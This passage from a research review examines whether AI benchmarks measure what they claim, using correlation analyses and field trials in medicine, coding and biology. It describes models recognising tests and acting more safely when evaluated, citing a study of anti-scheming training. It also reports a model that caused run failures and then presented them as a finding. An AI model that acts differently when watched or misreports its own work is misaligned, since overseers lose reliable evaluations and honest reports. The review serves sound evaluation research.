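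Modeling separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. The gain for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark was 0.011, between the gains for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016) and two knowledge benchmarks (0.002). The answers therefore did not support separating reasoning from knowledge any more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

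Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were the clearest exception. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on them. Using two abilities instead of one raised AUC by 0.062 for these pairs. The two kinds of benchmark give different information, but they may still reflect one trait. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal and zero on over-refusal, so differences in general caution would produce a negative correlation. The statistical model with a single ability cannot represent a negative correlation, which would inflate the gain from using two. The correlation is only −0.42, so models may also differ in a separate skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

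### Benchmarks that resemble the wrong group

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result published for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

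BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023) had suggested this result, so the comparison tested a prediction on mostly new data. Part of BBQ's similarity to the reasoning benchmarks may still come from the test method. BBQ is a multiple-choice test marked by exact match, as are about half of the reasoning benchmarks, while several other bias benchmarks measure gaps between demographic groups.

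A second case, DecodingTrust-Fair, provides weaker evidence. It asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes such as age, education, race and gender, and measures how much the predictions differ between groups. Its absolute correlation with knowledge benchmarks was 0.14 higher than with bias benchmarks. But the team chose this hypothesis after seeing the correlation in the same data, so the test is partly circular. The correlation with knowledge was negative, possibly because models that know more about existing inequality make predictions that differ more between groups, which lowers their scores.

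If the bias benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct traits, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate better than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for gender and race scores from the same benchmark than for gender scores from different benchmarks. Some correlation within a benchmark would be expected, because a model with one prejudice may well have another, but that does not explain why different benchmarks' scores for the same prejudice correlated so poorly.

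### Judge scoring and the refusal label

Desai and colleagues examined what predicts whether two of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models alike. Their regression used two predictors, whether the pair had the same label and whether it had the same scoring format. When they classified format only by whether a judge model did the scoring, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for label. They concluded that shared judge scoring predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does.

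In this subset, however, the two predictors are almost the same. The paper's tables show that every benchmark with a judge is a refusal benchmark, and the only refusal benchmark without a judge is the multiple-choice part of SGBench. The tables appear to list ten benchmarks for refusal, eight for reasoning and two for comprehension, which makes 190 pairs.

| Pair | Same label? | Same format (judge or not)? | Number of pairs |
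|---|---|---|---|
| Two judge-scored refusal benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 36 |
| Two reasoning or two comprehension benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 29 |
| A judge-scored refusal benchmark and a reasoning or comprehension benchmark | No | No | 90 |
| A reasoning and a comprehension benchmark | No | Yes | 16 |
| SGBench multiple choice and a reasoning or comprehension benchmark | No | Yes | 10 |
| SGBench multiple choice and a judge-scored refusal benchmark | Yes | No | 9 |

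In 155 of the 190 pairs, label and format either both match or both differ, so these pairs cannot separate the two explanations. Only the 35 pairs in the last three rows can. Sixteen of them compare a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and capability benchmarks correlate strongly whatever their labels. The other 19 all involve SGBench. The large difference between the coefficients therefore arises mainly because capability benchmarks correlate with one another and SGBench, a multiple-choice refusal test, correlates with them too.

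The SGBench result still suggests that choosing the safe option from a list is a different task from refusing a harmful request in conversation. But it comes from one benchmark, and the change of format also changed what the model had to do, so the result is not evidence that judges biased the scores. A finer classification, which also separated multiple choice from other exact-match tests, gave coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label, both significant. This suggests that the label does matter, though the same overlap affects that analysis.

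The team repeated the analysis with Llama-3.3-70B instead of Qwen3-30B as the judge on four benchmarks. The gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58, so a quirk of Qwen3-30B is unlikely to explain the result. The other judge-scored benchmarks in the subset kept the specialised judges their creators had chosen. Changing the judge did not change any benchmark's format category, so the repeat analysis could not separate judge scoring from refusal. It also would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

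A better test would fill in the missing cells of Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Researchers could present the same harmful requests as conversations and as multiple-choice questions, and score the same reasoning problems by exact match and by a judge. Hua and colleagues scored science questions in both of these ways, although their aim was to study prompt sensitivity.

### General ability

A high correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure reasoning if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them. Suppose that general ability accounts for 70 percent of the variance in each benchmark's scores, a specific skill for 10 percent and noise for 20 percent. Two reasoning benchmarks would then correlate at 0.8, only slightly more than the 0.7 correlation between a reasoning benchmark and a history quiz, which share only general ability.

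Partial correlation removes the shared part. If *r*(AB) is the correlation between two benchmarks and *r*(Ag) and *r*(Bg) are their correlations with general ability, the partial correlation is

(*r*(AB) − *r*(Ag) *r*(Bg)) / √((1 − *r*(Ag)²)(1 − *r*(Bg)²))

In the example, each benchmark correlates at √0.7 with general ability. The partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.7)/0.3, or 0.33, for the two reasoning benchmarks, and 0 for reasoning and history. This difference is easier to see than the one between the original correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

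Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. Their models with public sizes ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so general ability must have varied greatly. Adjusting for it might separate reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks more clearly and make BBQ look less like a reasoning test. But if reasoning is a large part of general ability, the adjustment would also remove much of the construct that reasoning benchmarks are meant to measure. It therefore makes sense to report the correlations with and without the adjustment.

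The Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews several earlier studies that found a dominant factor of this kind. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in benchmark results across 591 models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single component explained about 80 percent across 77 models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that current reporting makes benchmarks look less closely related than they are.

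### Safety scores that track capability

The best-known use of this idea in AI safety is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety. The paper's method has three steps.

1. They collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MMLU, and put every benchmark on the same scale.
2. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, and used it as each model's capability score.
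3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark.

For 26 chat models, the component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in the capability scores. Its correlation was 0.787 with MT-Bench and 0.621 with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The team had classed both as tests of alignment with human preferences. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675. A developer could therefore have raised the MT-Bench score just by training a more capable model.

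A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is a good reason to distrust a claim of safety progress that rests on that benchmark alone. It does not establish that the benchmark fails to measure safety. Companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and some safe behaviour requires capability, such as recognising that a request is dangerous. Ren and colleagues conclude from a high correlation that a benchmark probably measures capability instead of a distinct safety trait, which is more than a correlation can show. They are more careful about low correlations, which they say do not necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality. Random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

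The later results from Desai and colleagues support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more with capability benchmarks than with safety benchmarks of other kinds, but the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04.

### Separating model size from capability

Kearns, a co-author of *Measuring what Matters*, suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. A factor analysis explains many test scores by a few hidden variables, called factors. It estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor (the test's loading) and treats the rest of the score as error specific to that test. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues used, has no such error term, so quirks of individual tests can end up in the estimates of capability. But ordinary factor analysis doesn't account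 for the fact that larger models tend to score higher.

The thesis combines the two approaches and applies them to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems.

1. Adjust each task's accuracy for guessing and convert it to a log-odds scale, log((*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)), where *B* is the accuracy and *c* the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, a rise from 90 to 95 percent then counts about 2.7 times as much as a rise from 50 to 55.
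2. Estimate how many factors the data support by comparing them with random data. The answer was five.
3. Fit a factor model in which the logarithm of a model's parameter count helps to predict its score on each factor.
4. Compare the result with simpler versions that leave out the conversion, the size term or both.

In the plain version one factor dominated. In the full version, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, the variance was spread more evenly.

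| Version | Share of explained variance, largest factors |
|---|---|
| Plain factor analysis | 72%, 16% |
| Converted scores, no size term | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted scores and size term | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion caused by model size. Size is unlikely to explain the change, because converting the scores split the dominant factor just as well without any information about size, as the middle row shows. Size also still explains between 38 and 55 percent of the variation in each of the three largest new factors, compared with 47 percent in the old dominant factor. The size term did improve two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, so it may still be useful.

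Predicting new scores is a stronger test of a method than fitting existing ones. For each task, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the held-out task from the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models, and then predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. Its advantage over principal components was not significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70 percent of that advantage came from a single task about sequences of events. The new method had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a method with no real advantage would do at least that well about 18 percent of the time.

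The factors' names are based on which tasks load on them, and other interpretations are possible. The largest factor seemed to involve simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and an intuition for sarcasm or wordplay, and the third keeping track of several steps. In an exploratory analysis like this one, researchers can "rotate" the factors, replacing them with mixtures of one another, without changing how well the model fits. The shares of 41 and 36 percent therefore depend partly on the choice of rotation. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so no analysis of these data could separate the capabilities from skill at multiple-choice tests.

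### Splitting a benchmark into questions

A benchmark's total score can hide differences between its questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for them with multidimensional item response theory. In the standard version with two dimensions, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*)))

Each model has two abilities, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. Each question has a difficulty *b* and two discrimination values, *a*₁ and *a*₂, which measure how sharply success on it depends on each ability.

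The developers collected the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. They fitted their statistical model without specifying which benchmark was meant to measure what, then named each dimension according to the questions that depended on it. They called the two dominant dimensions safety and general reasoning, and found the same two when they repeated the analysis from scratch.

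Most benchmarks depended on the expected dimension, but some did not, or did so only in part.

- BBQ depended much more on general reasoning than on safety.
- WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, also depended more on reasoning, but in reverse. It gives a better safety score for failing to provide the knowledge, so models that reason better score worse.
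- In HarmBench, ordinary harmful requests depended mostly on safety, while requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, did so much less.
- In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts depended more on safety and the harmless ones, which test for over-refusal, more on reasoning.

These results are useful for deciding which questions to report separately. A developer whose WildJailbreak average rose could check whether the model had become harder to manipulate or had just stopped refusing harmless requests. The BBQ result is more convincing because Burnell and colleagues, Desai and colleagues and now Ai2 all reached it by different methods. It would be even more convincing if someone reduced a model's social bias without changing its reasoning and found that BBQ accuracy stayed almost the same.

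The analysis does not provide enough support for the label "safety". Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, so the analysis was likely to find a dimension that such benchmarks share. This dimension could be a general readiness to refuse, or it could result partly from how these benchmarks collect and score answers. Finding the same dimensions again in the same data shows that the estimates are reliable, but it does not establish what the dimensions are.

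Analyzing different benchmarks produces different dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors across eight safety benchmarks and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined only HarmBench and rejected the idea that the benchmark measures a single trait, but could not determine which constructs the additional dimensions represent.

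The statistics are also open to doubt. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were developed. A school test may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas BenchMIRT has 100 models and 34,000 questions. Many models are also closely related, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated test takers. The formula also assumes that once a model's abilities are known, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. Hardy and colleagues found violations of this assumption in leaderboard data.

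### When benchmarks with the same name disagree

When two harmlessness benchmarks rank models very differently, researchers should check whether noise could explain the difference before concluding that one of them is invalid. The observed correlation between two benchmarks is approximately the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 and the true correlation is 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.49. Using few questions lowers reliability and so weakens the observed correlation. The version of MATH that Desai and colleagues used, for example, had only 30 problems.

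The benchmarks may also measure different parts of the same construct. In *BenchBrowser*, a paper on a tool that searches benchmarks for questions on a given topic, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of questions about Hinduism. The models that led on one set, a multiple-choice test, ranked almost last on the other, which asked them to choose how a passage continues. The change of format may explain the drop, but the two sets may also cover different knowledge, since the multiple-choice test deals mainly with the hierarchy of deities.

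This objection is stronger for safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that validating them against one another makes little sense, because they target different harms instead of one underlying competence. A model could be very good at protecting private data and poor at resisting requests for malware. Desai and colleagues accept the point and compare such constructs to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that need not correlate. They do not treat the weak correlations among safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction.

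The objection is sound, but a benchmark with several parts then needs a different justification. The Apgar score is justified by how its total helps doctors decide which babies need attention, not by agreement among its parts. Developers of a safety benchmark with several parts would likewise need to explain why they chose those parts and weights, and what the total predicts. They could still use correlations within each part. Two tests of resistance to requests for malware ought to agree, even if neither agrees with a test of privacy. Developers should name the parts and the expected correlations before they see the data, so that they can't use the objection to excuse every bad result.

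Few of the benchmarks available for comparison have been validated themselves. Desai and colleagues therefore compare each benchmark with every other benchmark that has the same label, so that no single bad one decides the result. This works only if most of the group is sound. Suppose that four of five reasoning benchmarks give high scores mainly to models that have memorised their questions, and that the same models have memorised all four. Scores on those four will agree closely, and the fifth, which contains new problems and does measure reasoning, will look invalid. Adding more benchmarks with the same fault would make the fifth look even worse. To find out which benchmark measures reasoning, researchers would have to edit the questions so that memorised answers are wrong, or check which scores predict how well the models reason in actual use.

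## Predicting performance outside the benchmark

If a benchmark measures reasoning, models that score well on it should also reason well on tasks that its creators neither wrote nor graded. Psychologists call performance on such outside tasks a criterion. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of criterion evidence. The evidence is predictive if the outcome comes after the test, as when researchers compare doctors' exam scores with their later careers, and concurrent if researchers measure both at about the same time. The distinction matters less for language models, because a fixed version of a model doesn't change between the test and the outcome.

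A criterion is independent of a benchmark if they share only the capability being measured. Researchers can use different items and a different scorer, answer format and data source for the criterion. Otherwise, the benchmark can appear to predict the criterion because of a method effect, such as one judge model's bias toward long answers, or memorised material from a shared source. The graders shouldn't know the benchmark scores, as in human checks on a judge model.

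Even with an independent criterion, the correlation can mislead. A noisy criterion hides a real relation, as unreliable human marks do. So does a narrow range of ability. If benchmark and criterion correlate at *r* over a wide group of models, and benchmark scores in a narrower group have a standard deviation *u* times as large, the correlation in the narrower group is approximately

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

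With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation among the leading models is 0.32. A benchmark can therefore predict performance well over all models and still be of little help in choosing among the leading ones. Adding a few very weak models to a study of leading ones can likewise raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.8.

### Passing tests and merging code

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, changed only how patches are scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. Normally, a model writes a patch (a change to the code) for an issue, and automated tests determine whether it passes. METR instead asked four maintainers, who review changes for three of the projects, whether they would merge each patch into the code. The patches covered 95 of the issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and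 GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by models, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68 percent of them. To allow for this noise in the reviews, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

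The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 patches, the 68 percent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. Across the five models, roughly 56 percent of patches passed the tests and 21 percent also satisfied a maintainer. Dividing the 21 percent by 0.55 instead of 0.68 would reduce the gap to about 18 points, and dividing it by 0.81 would increase the gap to about 30. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the acceptance rate for those patches and so exaggerated the gap, but none of this is enough to remove it.

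The tests also measured differences between models poorly. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. Claude Opus 4 passed on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would merge was only minimally higher. METR also found that merge rates rose more slowly over time than test scores, but this evidence is weak, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

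Automated tests can also reject valid patches. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a patch can be written to check that particular change rather than every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 issues.

A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore reasonable evidence that a model's code passes tests, but it overstates how often a project would accept the code unchanged. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

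### A benchmark index and office work

Two models with similar combined benchmark scores can still perform differently at work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Kelly Hong compared six models on hand-graded tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the index. No model met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

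*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, whose tasks included graphic design, data analysis and planning research. A model's score was the share of rubric items its output satisfied, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could hand the task over. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), that round had 11 tasks, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. They were also close on the index, so the index matched how the two leaders compared on the tasks in October, but it did not match how their successors compared a month later.

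Chance could account for part of the new gap. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 30.

An index can also hide opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Neither overall score would predict performance well in a job that needed mostly one skill.

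Tests built from professional work also disagree about which model is better. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Epoch's tasks reflect the needs and house style of one research organisation, while GDPx concentrates on fields where its developers expect AI to be most valuable. The 17-point gap is good evidence that the index can't replace a trial at Epoch, but much weaker evidence about which model is better at work in general.

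The percentages on Epoch's tasks can also mislead, because a model can satisfy most of a rubric and still make one error that ruins the result. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch had also removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the finding that no model meets the standard is partly a result of how Epoch chooses the tasks.

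### Exam questions and patient records

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and developers often cite high scores on it as evidence of medical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues tested this claim against patient records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they found ten patients whose doctors had written the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. The models had to reach the clinical decision from the patient's notes, without a list of options.

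The table gives the percentages for seven models. The last column can be calculated from the other three because every question has ten matched cases, but its values are approximate since the published figures are rounded.

| Model | MedQA | All patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
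| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Alaa and colleagues compared the third and fourth columns, saw little improvement, and concluded that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success with similar patients. That comparison understates the relation because the figure for all cases includes the cases matched to correct answers. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. On average, the models were right on 45 percent of cases when they had answered the matching question correctly and on 23 percent when they had not. Some of this difference may be because common conditions are easy in both settings, but the exam questions still gave some information about what a given model knew.

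Seven models are too few to show whether MedQA ranks models in the same order as the patient cases. The Spearman coefficient between the two sets of scores is −0.04, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Removing GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the patient notes, changes the coefficient to 0.12.

Alaa and colleagues accept that matching on the answer may be a poor guide to clinical similarity, since two patients can share a diagnosis but present very different problems. The change of format also explains part of the drop in accuracy, because every model did worse on MedQA itself when the questions had more options.

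### Medical advice to the public

A doctor chooses what goes into a clinical record, but members of the public have to decide for themselves what to tell a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, they named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. Doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

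The researchers measured success at several stages, which makes it possible to see where it was lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a participant's conversation with the model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

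People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

Nearly half of the loss occurred before the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 transcripts the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The rest of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

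The team tested whether a benchmark would have predicted this by selecting 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on these questions with the participants' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases the model scored above 80 percent on the benchmark while participants scored below 20 percent. Because the study had only three models but ten scenarios, the comparison is better evidence on whether MedQA predicts which scenarios people find difficult than on whether it ranks models correctly.

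The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied differently and only weakly predicted the human results. Such a simulation has a more realistic format than an exam, but a model playing a patient may describe symptoms much more clearly than a worried person would.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

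Biology benchmarks raise a similar problem, because developers and governments use them to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff measured the results with laboratory instruments, without knowing which group each sample came from. The criterion therefore had no items, scorer or format in common with any written benchmark.

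Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

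Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the separate tasks, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without (*P* = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded, a larger share of participants reached the step with models than without. After seeing the low completion rates, the team designed an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

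Benchmark results for the same generation of models were more impressive. A 2025 study by Justen, cited by Hong and colleagues, reported that leading models outperformed experts on tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their trial partly for their scores on such tests, including one on cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA. Yet in the trial's cloning task, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and participants who used them requested the correct materials no more often than those who did not.

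The contrast is informative but loose, because nobody had worked out what completion rate a given benchmark score implied. The trial also compared people who had access to models with people who had none, so it can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more than a lower-scoring one. It does test whether success at answering experts' questions carries over to helping beginners. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes the same distinction for a simpler case. Finding errors inserted into a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help a user work out why an experiment failed.

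### Users, tools and setting

A benchmark's defenders can reply that these failures came largely from how people used the models, and so don't show that the benchmark is faulty. Participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, and two fifths of the participants with access to models in the biology trial never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

The reply is right about narrow claims. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, which is consistent with the claim that they had the medical knowledge. But the results refute the inference that people who use the models will therefore reach better answers. In Kane's terms, this is a failure of extrapolation, and whoever extends the claim from the model to its users is responsible for it. The reply fails for a benchmark presented as a measure of helpfulness to patients, because being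 helpful includes drawing out missing symptoms and making the right answer easy to recognise.

Benchmark rankings can also mislead buyers if users have more difficulty with some models than with others. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a benchmark. If people who use them succeed in 50, 45 and 40 percent of cases, the benchmark greatly overstates success but ranks the models correctly. If people succeed in 40, 45 and 50 percent of cases instead, some models must be easier to use than others, and a buyer who relied on the benchmark would choose the one with which people succeed least often. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to assign people at random to several models, preferably more than three.

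Researchers can test the explanation by changing the users or the tools while keeping the model the same. If training people to use the models removes most of the gap, the users' lack of skill was probably the cause. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before the trial, and found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This is evidence against the idea that more use alone would have helped, though more skilled use still might have. The team thinks that benchmarks may exaggerate how useful models are to untrained novices, and that the trial may also understate what skilled users could achieve.

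### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently on a safety benchmark than in use if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 20 percent of the situations it classifies as real and in 1 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90 percent of a benchmark's items as tests, its measured rate of harmful action is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 percent. If it classifies only 5 percent of real situations as tests, its rate in use is about 19 percent.

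Rewording the items may not reveal this. A paraphrase usually keeps the features that let a model recognize a test, such as a tidy scenario with a convenient temptation, so the rate would stay near 2.9 percent under every wording. A second judge model wouldn't help either, because the benchmark would already record the model's behaviour correctly.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. This shows that models can often recognise tests when asked to, but not that they behave differently as a result.

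*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that training the OpenAI model o3 against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced their rate in tests from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that being aware of a possible test made covert actions less frequent. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the ability to tell tests from real use is becoming more common.

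Researchers can make tests harder to recognise as tests by building them from real conversations, and then check whether behaviour gets worse as the tests become more realistic. Behaviour in actual use is the most independent criterion, but serious failures there may be very rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, researchers must examine about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. To distinguish that model from one that fails twice as often, they would need roughly 235,000 conversations with each.
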